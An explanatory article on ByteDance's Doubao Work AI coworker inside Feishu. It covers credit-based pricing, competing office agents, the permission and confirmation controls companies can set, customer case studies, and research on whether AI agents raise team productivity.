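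Companies usually buy office software by the seat, paying a fixed price for each employee with an account, however much that employee uses it. A usage-based price depends on how much work the software does. The American software company Salesforce sells its own AI coworker both ways. According to Salesforce's *Billing Considerations for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, an employee with a seat licence can search customer records without using credits, unless administrators skip part of the licence setup.

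Per-seat pricing works well for a personal agent, which has one user, but poorly for a shared one. If ByteDance charged a flat price per agent, a hundred employees could share one account and run the agent all day. If it charged for everyone who might give the agent a task, a company would pay for many people who rarely do. With a quota, the bill depends on how much work the agent does, regardless of who assigns it.

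However, credits make the bill harder to predict. A finance department can calculate the cost of seats a year in advance from the number of employees, but it can't easily estimate how many credits an agent will use when the agent also acts without being asked. One busy team may also use up credits that another team needs. Monthly limits reduce this risk, but an agent that reaches its limit on the 25th may be unable to help with the month-end report.

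Feishu has also offered companies two AI plans and sold extra quota separately for AI meeting notes and for Aily, its platform for creating agents. Companies could buy this quota from Feishu staff or in the administration console. 钛媒体 gives no price for an AI coworker and no estimate of how many credits one uses in a month, so a company would have to measure its credit use during the free trial.

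The change is part of a wider move from per-seat subscriptions to charges for consumption, transactions or results, which the investment bank Goldman Sachs described in a report on a visit to Silicon Valley, according to 龙. ByteDance charges for consumption, so a customer presumably pays for an agent's failed attempts as well as its successes.

### How the choice of model changes the price

Credits pay for computing power. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes a little computing time. An agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot because its software sends the model all the accumulated text again at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 40,000 at the twentieth, for a total of 420,000 over the twenty steps. Suppliers can lower the cost with a cache, which stores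 text the model has already processed so that it doesn't have to start again each time.

Some models also cost more to run than others. On 29 October ByteDance gave companies with a team or enterprise subscription a choice of models from three other Chinese developers: Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. 李 (2026) explains in *豆包工作开放企业第三方模型调用能力，首批接入 Kimi、GLM、DeepSeek，调用按用量扣减 AI 点数* that companies do not need a separate contract with the developers. Doubao Work deducts the usage from the companies' existing credits.

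On 12 November ByteDance added a credit multiplier to each model in the selection menu. 凤凰网科技's *豆包工作接入Kimi、GLM和DeepSeek模型，不同模型按倍率消耗额度* (2026) explains that a lower multiplier means fewer credits for a similar task. Simple, small tasks stayed free, and some models became cheaper at certain times on working days and holidays. ByteDance also temporarily cut the multipliers of two light models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and its own Doubao 2.1 Lite.

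The reduced multiplier for both was 0.01, according to DoNews and 差评's *当大伙都在为token发愁时，豆包工作快把花费干成0元了？* (2026). Usage that would take 100 credits at a multiplier of 1 therefore takes one. The multipliers for the stronger models, 0.65 for Doubao 2.1 Pro and 0.80 for GLM 5.3, are less certain because they come from a column by the technology blogger 数码前卫派, not an official price list. The 500-yuan monthly plan in that column is only an illustration.

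It is also unclear whether the multipliers apply to AI coworkers, and 凤凰网科技 does not mention shared agents. The multipliers appear in a menu where a person chooses a model for Doubao Work, and members of a group chat may not have that choice. ByteDance could choose one model for every shared agent or let administrators decide. Similar rules would make sense, since AI coworkers draw on the same quota.

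It is even less safe for a company to budget around the promotional prices, such as the 0.01 multiplier. AI coworkers work in Feishu, and 差评 told its readers on 21 November that Feishu accounts could not yet get the offers and advised them to log in with a personal Doubao account instead.

### What one task cost

The clearest confirmed price comes from a personal plan, which cost 68 yuan a month for 9,000 credits. 差评's tester used it to have GLM 5.3 program a three-dimensional seaside cottage with a lighthouse, moving waves, and a switch between day and night. The job took 350 credits:

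350 × (68 ÷ 9,000) ≈ 2.64 yuan

(差评 gives 2.67 yuan, probably because of rounding.) A month's credits would cover about 25 such jobs. This is only a rough guide to the cost, because companies may pay a different price per credit and making a 3D model is not typical office work.

The 2.64 yuan in credits is small compared with wages. If an employee costs the company 60 yuan an hour, it pays for less than three minutes of work, while ten minutes spent checking the agent's result costs 10 yuan. For single tasks of this size, the price per credit matters less than how much checking and correction the agent needs. The price matters more for an agent that follows several busy groups all day, because it may run hundreds of times without anyone requesting a result.

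DoNews reports a broader test of 50 office tasks, including financial research, slides and data processing. The average cost was 0.065 yuan with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 3.134 yuan with GLM 5.3 and 3.990 yuan with Kimi K3.1 Pro. With DeepSeek, more than 88% of the tests were free. DoNews puts the cost with GLM and Kimi at 50–70% of what similar products charge, and the cost with DeepSeek at 10%.

These comparisons may be unreliable. DoNews names neither the competing products nor the testers, and its article reads like promotion. 差评 is just as enthusiastic and reports nearly the same percentages, so the two may not be independent. Neither says how good the results were across all the tasks, which matters because a cheap model that needs three attempts may take more of an employee's time than an expensive one that succeeds on the first.

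The lowest prices could also disappear quickly. In another test in DoNews, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 19.6 credits to program an animation of a rocket launch and landing, which took about 50 minutes. If ByteDance raised the multiplier from 0.01 to 0.10, the same job would use 196 credits. That would still be cheap, but a company running thousands of automatic tasks a month would notice the increase.

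### Users and revenue in November

ByteDance and Tencent, the owner of WeChat, published figures for their office agents on 18 November. Tencent's WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users in early November, compared with more than eight million for Doubao Work, according to Yicai Global. WorkBuddy's annualised revenue had passed 500 million dollars. Doubao Work reached more than two billion yuan (about 300 million dollars) in annual recurring revenue from businesses within three months of its launch.

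WorkBuddy appears to earn about two thirds more, but the two amounts measure different things. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of active subscriptions and normally excludes one-off purchases. Tencent instead took WorkBuddy's sales over the latest seven days and projected them over a full year. Its figure of 500 million dollars a year corresponds to about 9.6 million dollars in that week.

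Annualising one week's revenue can be misleading. If a customer pays 1,200 yuan for a one-year subscription, annual recurring revenue includes 1,200 yuan. But if Tencent counts the whole payment in the week it arrives, the annualised figure includes more than 62,000 yuan for the same customer. Tencent may avoid this by spreading the payment over the year, but a discount campaign or a rush to buy extra credits would still raise the figure. Growth can also make the figure too low. WorkBuddy's revenue in the third quarter was more than five times that of the second, and at anything like that pace, even an accurate figure for one week would soon be an underestimate.

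The customers also differ, since ByteDance counted only businesses, while Yicai Global mentions no such limit for WorkBuddy. When Doubao Work launched in August, it replaced an existing enterprise version of Doubao inside Feishu, 龙 reports, so some of the two billion yuan may come from customers who already had a subscription rather than from new sales. The figure is still impressive for a three-month-old product.

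Daily user counts may include people who opened the program only to collect credits. In November ByteDance gave individuals 200 credits for each day they signed in, 400 on Mondays, and 8,800 in total for 30 days, almost as many as the 68-yuan plan includes.

Token consumption is a better measure of actual use. Tencent reported that WorkBuddy consumed over 100 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 10 million per daily user, enough for more than 20 jobs like the 420,000-token example above. A few very heavy users could account for much of the total, but ordinary chat alone probably would not produce it.

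None of these figures measures sales of shared agents. ByteDance had only just begun charging for them when it published its revenue, so they can have contributed very little to it. Zhang reports that the more than 1,000 companies ByteDance mentioned in December took part in the trial programme, and ByteDance has not said how many of them pay.

### WorkBuddy, Qwen and Kuku AI

Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu launched their office agents before ByteDance did. All four products now offer outside models, so they differ less in model choice than in the workplace data they can access. The table combines the models 龙 listed in August with DoNews' September comparison of the platforms.

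| Product | Workplace data | Models | Shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Work (ByteDance) | Feishu chats, documents, meeting notes and calendars | Doubao, Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek | Yes, open to all Feishu companies since December |
| WorkBuddy (Tencent) | WeCom documents, tables, email, calendars and contacts; Tencent Meeting and Tencent Docs | Hunyuan, GLM, MiniMax, Kimi, DeepSeek | No confirmed example |
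| Qwen office agent (Alibaba) | DingTalk chats, meetings, documents and approvals | Qwen, GLM, DeepSeek | No separate AI colleague in September |
| Kuku AI (Baidu) | No confirmed link to a workplace platform | DeepSeek, GLM and others | No confirmed example |

WorkBuddy's potential market includes the more than ten million organisations that use WeCom. It operates WeCom through a command-line interface, much as agents operate Feishu. DoNews considers it a weakness that Tencent puts WorkBuddy in its cloud business and WeCom in its WeChat business. The agent can call WeCom's functions, but the two products do not fully share data, permissions or memory. ByteDance had a similar split until its July reorganisation.

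Alibaba put DingTalk's business unit in charge of its Qwen office agent. Employees open the agent inside DingTalk, where it can use more than 1,000 commands across 25 parts of the platform. It also has organisation-wide skills and a shared workspace, and benefits from DingTalk's customer base of more than 26 million organisations.

DoNews overstates the difference from ByteDance's product when it argues that Alibaba's agent can only speed up existing procedures and won't move work between departments on its own initiative. The difference is real but may not last, because an agent that can read group chats and start approvals has most of the tools it would need, and Alibaba could add a trigger and a separate account.

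In spring 2026 DingTalk was also testing a company membership for another agent, Wukong, that combined seats with a usage quota, according to its *Wukong Enterprise Membership FAQ*. The customer assigns seats to employees and manages how much they use. ByteDance could do something similar, with seats for personal agents and credits for shared ones.

Baidu's Kuku AI is the least like an AI coworker. It comes from Baidu's document service, Wenku, and received its Chinese name and a separate desktop program on 14 August. Employees can use it to produce documents, but without a link to their employer's chats and approvals, it would depend on what they provide.

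Tencent or Alibaba may have introduced a shared agent since DoNews compared them in September, but Yicai Global's report of 19 November mentions none. It describes all three large companies as building on platforms they already had. On this evidence, ByteDance led in shared agents at the start of December, but probably only by a short time, because both rivals already have the platform, the models and the commands.

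### What ByteDance hopes to gain

钛媒体 identifies three commercial aims: to bring Doubao's models into more real company work, to turn Feishu from a collaboration tool into a platform for AI work, and to find a way to charge companies for AI.

The first aim is to gain experience that public text can't provide. According to 龙, Baidu vice-president Wang Ying has said that new knowledge from people will matter more as models finish learning from public data. An agent that compiles purchase orders encounters exceptions and corrections that nobody publishes online. ByteDance can learn from such work which functions fail, even without training a model on customers' documents. 钛媒体 does not claim that ByteDance trains on these documents, and many companies would object to such training.

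ByteDance's decision to admit rival models fits the second aim better than the first. When a customer gives a task to Kimi, Doubao's model does not perform it. *豆包工作开放企业第三方模型调用能力；启元机器人接入WorkBuddy* (王, 2026) interprets the decision as a move from competition between models to competition between platforms. If a better model appears, customers can select it without leaving Feishu.

A shared agent strengthens this position because it becomes more useful to the team over time. After a year, it may have hundreds of corrections in its memory and dozens of skills that depend on Feishu's tables and approvals. A company that moved to DingTalk could copy its documents but would have to rebuild much of the agent's memory and skills. Customers therefore have a reason to ask in advance what they can export.

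The third aim has already been partly met. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, had 45.1% of the Chinese market for AI models sold as an online service in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research company IDC, cited by 王. The market was worth 10.63 billion yuan, so Volcano Engine's share was about 4.8 billion yuan in six months. Doubao Work's two billion yuan a year is much smaller, but the product reaches companies that want a finished product and have no programmers to build one from a model.

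### Why companies may hesitate

Integration is the first large cost. An AI coworker can use a company's Feishu documents once it has permission, but factory and customer systems need their own connections. Someone has to decide which fields the agent may change, test what happens when a record is missing, and repair the connection when the other system changes. For a restocking agent, this work could easily cost more than the credits. DoNews adds that the value of a team agent depends heavily on how much of the company's work is already digital.

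Data is a concern even when the connections work. 钛媒体 expects more caution in manufacturing, finance, healthcare and retail, where companies have complex systems and strict access rules. A hospital might accept an agent that summarises meetings but refuse to give it access to patient records. According to 龙, ByteDance says it encrypts data, keeps personal and company data apart, and records what agents do. These measures are necessary, but customers still have to trust ByteDance with their data.

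Outside models complicate that decision. ByteDance switched them on by default for subscribers on 29 October, and 李 reports that administrators can restrict them by developer, user or type of device. A bank that has approved ByteDance as a supplier may not have approved the developers of Kimi or GLM. It would need to know who runs each model, where the text goes and how long anyone keeps it.

The hardest customers to win may be the millions of organisations that already use DingTalk or WeCom. Doubao Work has connectors for both platforms, but its AI coworker takes its identity, department and permissions from Feishu. A company on another platform would have to move its chats, documents and approvals to Feishu, retrain its staff and perhaps replace software that depends on the old platform. WorkBuddy's enterprise version has a milder form of this problem because companies would also have to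 adopt an additional tool, according to DoNews.

ByteDance's most likely early buyers are companies that already use Feishu, especially those with much of their work in its chats and tables. They can start the 14-day trial with years of material for the agent to use. A company on DingTalk would probably need more than 14 days just to move its files.

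## 3 December 2026: what companies can set up and control

From 3 December, any Feishu enterprise customer could switch on ByteDance's shared agent. ByteDance had offered it only to selected companies since September, and getting an invitation had been the biggest obstacle for companies already using Feishu.

ByteDance also renamed the product from Doubao Work Partner to Doubao Work AI coworker (豆包工作AI同事), which makes it easier to tell apart from August's "work partners", the specialist agents that divide up one user's task. The Partner already worked for whole teams, so 钛媒体's argument that the renaming reflects a move from helping individuals to taking part in teamwork better describes the step from August to September. Zhang points to more practical changes, namely that employees can now find the product through Feishu's own search and that the agent can work directly in a company's business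 systems.

上观新闻 reports that a company receives free trial credits for 14 days when it switches the feature on. A busy team might use them up early. The trial also includes only about ten working days, which is enough for two weekly reports, but a company that wants to test the agent on its month-end accounts should time the trial to cover them.

### Where the figure of 1,000 companies comes from

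On the day it opened the product to everyone, ByteDance announced that more than 1,000 companies had connected. New customers can hardly account for that number, so it is almost certainly a count of the companies in the trial programme, as Zhang describes it.

Some participants may have begun to pay in November, when ByteDance started charging, while others may have tried the agent and stopped, so the figure is not a count of paying customers. "Connected" can also cover different levels of use. A company with one agent that compiles a weekly report counts as much as a company whose agents rearrange deliveries. 上观新闻 names three of the companies: Master Kong, known for instant noodles; the drinks maker Genki Forest; and Bosch's Chinese business. These are serious customers, but their names don't indicate how many of their employees work with the agent.

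### From creation to the staff directory

A Feishu administrator first decides which employees may create an AI coworker. An employee with permission then searches for the AI coworker app in Feishu and follows the instructions to give the agent a name and picture, choose its department and reporting manager, and select the colleagues it may work with.

The request then goes through an approval process, which the administrator can also configure, according to Feishu documentation cited by 钛媒体. Approval is a good time to check whether the agent needs everything in the request. If someone in sales has selected the whole company as collaborators for an agent that will only prepare sales reports, the approver can send the request back. After approval, the agent appears in the staff directory.

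Once the agent has an account, somebody still has to describe its duties, add it to the right group chats, and give it access to the documents and tools it needs. The reporting manager could help by resolving conflicts in the agent's instructions, as a manager would for a new employee. 上观新闻 mentions the manager but doesn't explain the manager's duties, so a company should define them itself.

### What the agent can do inside Feishu

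Team members can give the agent tasks in chats, documents and meetings at any time of day. Its main functions, as 上观新闻 and Zhang describe them, are:

- In chats, it can answer questions, pass information between groups and ask colleagues for missing details.
- It can create and edit documents, spreadsheets, presentations, images, videos and web pages.
- In meetings, it can look things up while people talk, report what it finds, and create tasks afterwards.
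- It can schedule events in calendars.
- It can handle approvals.
- It can receive and send company email.

Zhang explains that the agent can take part in a live meeting only if the meeting's owner has turned on AI summaries and allowed agents to join. The owner can therefore easily keep it out of a confidential discussion.

"Handling approvals" could mean starting a request, reminding the manager who has to sign it, or signing it. The first two save people some tedious work, but signing gives the agent authority over money or staff. A company should know which of these it is permitting before it switches the function on.

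Email also needs more caution than the other functions. If the agent emails a customer the wrong date, the customer may act on it before anyone in the company notices, whereas a colleague can correct a wrong date posted in a group chat.

### How the agent connects to a business system

Many tasks that begin in a chat have to be finished in other software. An online retailer may keep its orders in an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system and its stock in a warehouse management system (WMS), while a factory tracks production in its manufacturing execution system (MES). Zhang describes two ways to connect an AI coworker to such systems.

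The first way uses an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that other programs can send to a system. The company gives the agent access to some of these commands through a plug-in or connector, for example to look up an order, create a work order or update a stock figure. It can also build its own plug-in. The second way is for old software without an API. The agent operates the software through its screen, as Doubao Work did when it looked up trains in August.

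An API is usually the safer choice, because the company decides which commands to offer. For example, the company can let the agent look up and create orders but leave out the command that deletes them. An agent that works through a screen may be able to press any button its login allows, so the company has to restrict the login.

The company also chooses whose login the agent uses. According to Zhang, the agent can use the permissions of the employee handling the matter, or the company can give it a service account, which belongs to no particular employee. An automatic stock check across all of a chain's shops, for example, would normally need a service account. The choice is much the same as the one between Feishu's two permission models. For systems on its internal network, the company sets up a separate network channel.

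Once the company has authorised a connection, the agent can query data, fill in forms, prepare business documents and update the status of records. Unlike queries, the other three actions leave records that people in other departments may rely on, so mistakes can spread further.

Some companies can benefit a lot from queries alone. Zhang reports that Heng'an, a Chinese maker of hygiene products, has an AI coworker that follows up on returned goods. The agent recognises an enquiry in a group chat and looks up the return in the order and warehouse systems. If the goods have reached the warehouse but customer service hasn't created a return form, it reminds customer service. If the form exists but the warehouse hasn't booked the goods in, it reminds the warehouse. It escalates anything still open after three days and leaves complicated cases to people. As long as it only looks things up and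 sends reminders, a mistake will usually just result in an unnecessary message.

### One restocking order, as an illustration

Restocking a shop goes further, because the agent has to create an order. TechNode lists restocking stores among the uses ByteDance reports, but names no retailer and gives no figures, so the following example and its numbers are invented.

A retail chain has connected an AI coworker to its stock, sales and order systems. One of its shops sells bottled tea, which takes three days to be delivered. The chain's rule is to reorder when stock falls below five days' sales, which covers the delivery time and two days in reserve. Each order should bring the stock up to ten days' sales.

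1. Early on Monday, the agent reads the shop's stock and sales. The shop has 90 bottles left and sold 140 in the past seven days, or 20 a day.
2. The agent compares the stock with the rule. Five days' sales are 5 × 20 = 100 bottles, so the shop is 10 short. It also checks that no delivery is already on its way.
3. It drafts an order. Ten days' sales are 200 bottles, so the shop needs 110 more. The tea comes in cases of 12, so the agent rounds up to 10 cases, or 120 bottles.
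4. It sends the draft and the figures to the purchasing manager and asks her to confirm. She knows that the school next door closes for the holidays on Thursday, so she reduces the order to five cases, or 60 bottles.
5. After she confirms, the agent enters the order in the order system and checks that the system has accepted it. It then records the order number in a Feishu table and tells the shop's group chat to expect 60 bottles on Thursday.

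The chain can match the agent's permissions to these steps. The agent has to read stock and sales, draft an order, and submit it once the manager has agreed. It doesn't need permission to approve orders or change the stock count.

The arithmetic doesn't need a language model either. Ordinary stock software can apply the same rule every night, probably more cheaply and reliably. The agent is more useful when some of the information is outside the stock system. Suppose a shop assistant writes in the group chat on Sunday evening that a shelf has collapsed and 40 bottles are broken. The stock system still shows 90 bottles, but the shop has only 50, which will run out in two and a half days, before a normal delivery arrives. Stock software would miss this, while an agent that follows the chat could ask the manager for a faster delivery. Zhang similarly says that traditional automation needs fairly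 fixed inputs, while employees often just post a quick remark, a screenshot or an Excel file.

The chat can also mislead the agent. If the assistant has already corrected the stock count to 90 and the agent subtracts the 40 broken bottles again, the agent will order 13 cases instead of 10. The manager is much more likely to notice the mistake if the draft includes the assistant's message as well as the numbers.

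Adopt A Cow (认养一头牛), a Chinese dairy company, uses a similar sequence on a larger scale. Zhang reports that it has divided its supply-chain work among four AI coworkers. One calculates whether there is too much or too little milk, one tracks production, one handles shipping and transfers between warehouses, and one tracks customer orders. When somebody reports in the group chat that a production line has broken down, the agents can update the records, use the company's rules to calculate which regions will run short, and send a plan to the person responsible. Once that person confirms it, the agents carry out the plan and record the result in the system.

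This is better evidence than an invented shop, but it comes from the company's own description. Zhang said the arrangement had been running for four months, so it began around the start of August, before ByteDance launched Doubao Work on 25 August and the Partner in September. Adopt A Cow presumably started with an early version or a different product.

### Which controls are clear and which are only announced

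ByteDance announced several controls along with the opening, but the available descriptions differ a lot in detail.

| Control | What the company can set | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Creation and joining | Who may create an agent, and who approves it | Fairly clear, from Feishu documentation cited by 钛媒体 |
| Permissions | Which data the agent may read and which actions it may take | Clear in principle, but 上观新闻 gives no list of settings |
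| Collaborators | Which employees and departments may work with the agent | Detailed in Zhang |
| Sensitive information | Private groups, whose contents the agent does not pass on | The setting appears in Zhang, without a full account of how it works |
| Usage | A monthly cap on the credits that agents use | Fairly clear, from Feishu's help centre as cited by 钛媒体 |
| Key actions | Confirmation by a responsible person | Only announced, in 上观新闻 |

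Collaborator limits prevent employees outside a chosen range from finding the agent in search, messaging it privately or inviting it to a meeting. Zhang's list doesn't include group chats, so a company would need to test whether an employee outside the range can still give the agent a task in a group they both belong to.

Private groups address an issue 爱范儿 noticed in September, when its agent used information from one group to answer a question in another. Zhang still wants the agent to pass information between the editors and the video team, but sees no reason for it to know what the finance group is discussing. If a company marks a group as private, the agent should not share its contents elsewhere. However, someone has to remember to turn on the setting for each new sensitive group. For a chat about salaries, it would be simpler not to add the agent.

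A usage cap mainly controls spending. It can also stop an agent that keeps repeating the same failed step all night. But it offers little protection against a single expensive mistake, because an order for 6,000 bottles uses hardly more credits than an order for 60.

Human confirmation would catch that mistake, so it is the most important control in the restocking example. 上观新闻 says only that companies can have a responsible person confirm key actions. It doesn't define a key action or explain whether a company can add its own. It is also unclear whether Feishu blocks the action until the person responds, which would be much safer, or whether the agent is only instructed to ask first.

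In an example from 钛媒体, an agent that discovers a production problem should not necessarily be able to change the production plan without human confirmation. A company can test such a block during the free trial with something harmless, such as an order for a single bottle that nobody confirms. If the order goes through, the company needs to restrict the agent's permissions in the order system. It should also make sure that the agent can't use its approval function to confirm its own order.

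### The December test at 爱范儿

For its December test, 爱范儿 gave its agent a permanent job as the newsroom's project coordinator, with a department and a manager to report to. It also added the agent to the group chats of the editors, the video team and joint projects. In September, it had mostly given the agent separate tasks, such as finding news or programming the plug-in.

A coordinator is useful there because one article or video can involve several teams. The editors discuss topics in one chat, the video team plans filming and editing in another, and sales staff may make new requests at any time. Zhang admits that even the head of the newsroom can hardly follow all of it.

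When an editor shares a news story, the agent can add background material, find similar topics the team has already discussed, and enter the new topic in a Feishu table. If the story needs a video, the agent can ask the video team when they have time to film and pass the answer back to the editors. The agent also built a dashboard that shows how many topics arrive each day, what they are about, and the progress and state of the evidence for each.

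Meetings used to stall when the person who knew most about a project was absent, because somebody had to search old chats or try to reach that colleague. The editors can now ask the agent instead. If the table and the chats don't contain the answer, the agent can contact the colleague while the editors move on to the next topic.

Zhang calls the table of topics a business system, but it is part of Feishu, so it is weak evidence that the agent can work in outside software. The connection to the company's intranet is better evidence. The editors added a publishing tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Colleagues in a Feishu group could then ask the agent to turn their data into web pages and publish them on the intranet.

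This worked, but the task was fairly safe because a bad intranet page is easy to replace. Zhang also mentions the content management system that a technology site uses to publish its articles, where an error could reach the public, but does not describe giving the agent access to it.

Zhang mentions no failed task, wrong table entry or unwanted reminder by the coordinator, though there were probably some. Much of the account explains what the agent can do, not what it did on a particular day, and Zhang doesn't count its tasks or the corrections people made. In September, the same newsroom had openly described bugs in the plug-in. A coordinator's mistakes are also harder to notice than a programmer's. If the plug-in fails, somebody will complain, but if the agent leaves a topic out of the table, the dashboard will still look complete.

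## Whether shared agents make teams more productive

Zhang's newsroom did not time its coordinator's work, but three of ByteDance's customers have published before-and-after times, and each reports that one task now takes at least 80% less time. These figures are encouraging for the tasks themselves, but they do not show whether the whole team gets more done. Larger studies of AI at work suggest that much of the time saved on one step can be lost before anyone delivers a product.

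### What the customers report

| Company | Task | Before | With the agent | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IM Motors | Preparing material for one item in a supplier review | About 30 minutes | 5 minutes | The company, through media reports cited by 钛媒体 |
| Adopt A Cow | Daily calculation of surplus or missing milk | 4 hours | 30 minutes | The company, in Zhang |
| Heng'an | Replying to one enquiry about an order or return | About 3 minutes | 30 seconds | The company, in Zhang |
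| Bosch | Collecting fault reports from several chats | No figure | No figure | 钛媒体 |

IM Motors, a Chinese electric carmaker, uses an AI coworker in meetings to review work with its suppliers. The agent looks up the conclusions of earlier meetings and records the discussion. Afterwards it divides the results into tasks and tracks their progress. At 25 minutes saved per item, a 12-item meeting would need five hours less preparation.

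IM Motors also reports less rework after reviews. This could matter more than the preparation time, because an engineer who learns in the meeting that the group rejected a design last month doesn't spend a week on it again. But the company gives no figure, and 钛媒体 relies on media reports it doesn't name, so the whole case is second-hand.

At Bosch, a research and development team receives customers' fault reports in several group chats. Its agent collects them, writes a summary and reminds the person responsible to deal with each fault. The main benefit may be that engineers recognise patterns sooner, which measuring time saved would not capture. For example, an engineer who sees the reports side by side can notice that three customers have described the same fault in three different chats. There is no figure for this benefit either.

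Adopt A Cow's four-hour calculation compares the milk its farms supply with the milk its factories need. The company says the calculation is now shorter and that it gets warnings of an imbalance 48 hours earlier. Because milk spoils, two extra days to redirect a delivery could easily be worth more than the three and a half hours of office work saved. But earlier warnings tend to be less certain, and Zhang doesn't report how many proved right. Some of the improvement may also come from an earlier tool, since the arrangement seems to be older than the Partner.

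Heng'an gives the most detail. Its agent for returned goods went from a pilot to national use in 11 days, according to Zhang, and now covers 13 warehouses and 64 service providers. It handles more than 1,000 enquiries and reminders a day. If each reply used to take three minutes of an employee's time, the daily saving is:

1,000 × 2.5 minutes = 2,500 minutes ≈ 42 hours

That is a day's work for about five people. But the three minutes may include time when the person asking was waiting and the employee was doing something else, which would make the labour saving smaller. The 11 days are good evidence that connecting an agent need not take months, at least for a company whose order and warehouse systems already have interfaces the agent can use.

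Zhang points out that much of the work in these cases already followed fairly clear rules. Employees mainly had to move information between systems, files and group chats. These traits are probably the best guide to where other companies can expect similar results. For example, a returns department with written deadlines resembles Heng'an's quite closely, unlike a design team arguing over what customers want.

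### What a before-and-after figure leaves out

A measured before-and-after case can show that an agent can do a particular job in a real company, which a test on invented tasks can't. The case is less reliable for predicting the result in another company.

ByteDance has more than 1,000 connected companies to choose its examples from. If the agent made no difference in any of them and measured times varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 20%, the three luckiest companies would still see savings of roughly 60%. The savings in the table are larger, between 83% and 88%, so the agents probably did speed up these tasks. The median company on ByteDance's list may have gained a lot less, or nothing. ByteDance hasn't published how many companies tried the agent and gave up.

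The three cases also lack a comparison group. To use an agent, a company usually has to write down its rules, tidy its tables and agree on who is responsible for what, and these changes would save time even without the agent. Adopt A Cow compared its agent with the old manual method, but ordinary software might do the calculation just as quickly. A buyer would want to compare the agent with the cheapest alternative.

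Checking the agents' work and fixing their errors also reduce the time saved. If an engineer at IM Motors spends ten minutes making sure that the agent found the right earlier decision, the saving per item falls from 25 minutes to 15. If 2% of Heng'an's 1,000 daily replies were wrong and each took 15 minutes to sort out, the company would lose five hours a day, about an eighth of the 42 hours above. The error rate and the times for checking and fixing are invented, but every company spends some time on both, and none of these customers reports how much. They also don't report what they paid for credits and for the staff who set up the agents.

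The biggest weakness in the evidence is that ByteDance promises shorter handovers, while its customers mostly measured task and reply times. The half hour at IM Motors and the four hours at Adopt A Cow are each the length of a single task. Heng'an's agent does deal with handovers, but the company reports how fast the agent replies, not how many days pass between a parcel's arrival and the end of the case. A customer may learn in 30 seconds instead of three minutes that the warehouse has not booked in the parcel yet, but must still wait for the refund.

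Heng'an could have measured this without much trouble by randomly choosing six or seven of its 13 warehouses, switching the agent on there for a month, and comparing how long returns took in the two groups. The sample would have been small, and a customer-service team that deals with both groups might have changed its habits with both, which would hide part of the effect. Even so, the result would be more useful to another company than the present figures.

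Estimates by users are weaker evidence still. Members of the engineering team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, estimate that they put 70–80% of their work through the company's shared agent, Claude Tag, according to a video podcast cited by 爱范儿. They help make Anthropic's products, so they are hardly typical users. More importantly, the share of work that passes through a tool measures how much a team uses it, not whether it makes the team more productive.

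A 2025 experiment gives good reason to be careful with such impressions. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the research organisation METR gave 16 programmers 246 tasks from projects they knew well and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Afterwards the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with AI than without it. Agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown is of little interest today. People are probably still no better, though, at guessing how long a job would have taken them without help.

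### Experiments with teams

Stronger evidence requires researchers to randomly assign who works with AI. Ju and Aral (2025) did this in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, where 2,310 people made advertisements for a think tank. Some worked with another person, and the rest worked with an AI agent that could exchange messages with them and edit the same text and images. Participants produced more than 11,000 advertisements. The researchers ran a selection online, where they received about five million views.

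People with an AI partner produced 60% more per worker than human pairs and wrote better text, but the human pairs made better images. When the researchers ran the advertisements, the two groups' ads performed about equally well overall.

"Per worker" matters here because a human pair has two workers and a mixed pair has only one. If a human pair makes 100 advertisements, that is 50 per worker. If a person working with an agent makes 80, output per worker is 60% higher, although the team's total is a fifth lower. Counting this way makes sense if the second person can do other useful work, but it would mislead a manager who only wanted more advertisements from the same department.

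Agents may also increase communication rather than reduce it. In the experiment, the mixed pairs exchanged 137% more messages than the human pairs. Much of that was people telling the agent what to write, which replaced some of their own editing. They also sent fewer social messages. In a group chat with seven colleagues, everyone would see the instructions to the agent.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) comes closer to measuring what a team adds. In the experiment, 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems, either alone or in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist. The researchers randomly assigned access to AI. Judges rated solutions from pairs without AI 0.24 standard deviations higher than those from people working alone without it. Compared with the same baseline, solutions from people working alone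 with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher, and those from pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher.

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and adding a colleague to somebody who already had AI made little difference on average. This counts against the idea that AI is most valuable when a team shares it, although the pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a solution in the top tenth. But the participants had a single day and a well-defined problem. They did not have to wait for an approval or find out what another department had decided weeks earlier, which are the delays an AI coworker should reduce.

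Both experiments used models that are now far out of date, so their numbers are mainly of historical interest. Their designs also differ from ByteDance's product, and better models wouldn't change that. Ju and Aral gave each agent to one person. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave teams of two an AI that had no permanent account, no memory of earlier projects and no permission to act in the company's systems. Neither experiment tested an agent that takes instructions from a whole department for months.

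### More code, but fewer extra releases

Research on programmers is more recent and shows what can happen to a saving after the first step, because software development leaves a record of each stage from the first change to the finished release.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product. The number of pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later had to reverse did not rise.

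This is an impressive result, and the stable reversal rate is evidence that the developers didn't merely produce twice as much bad code. But developers ordered to double their number of changes can split one large change into two small ones, and it is difficult to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the order. At a constant rate, twice as many changes also means twice as many reversals. A team that reversed two changes out of 100 before now reverses four out of 200, and it has twice as many changes to review.

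MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads.

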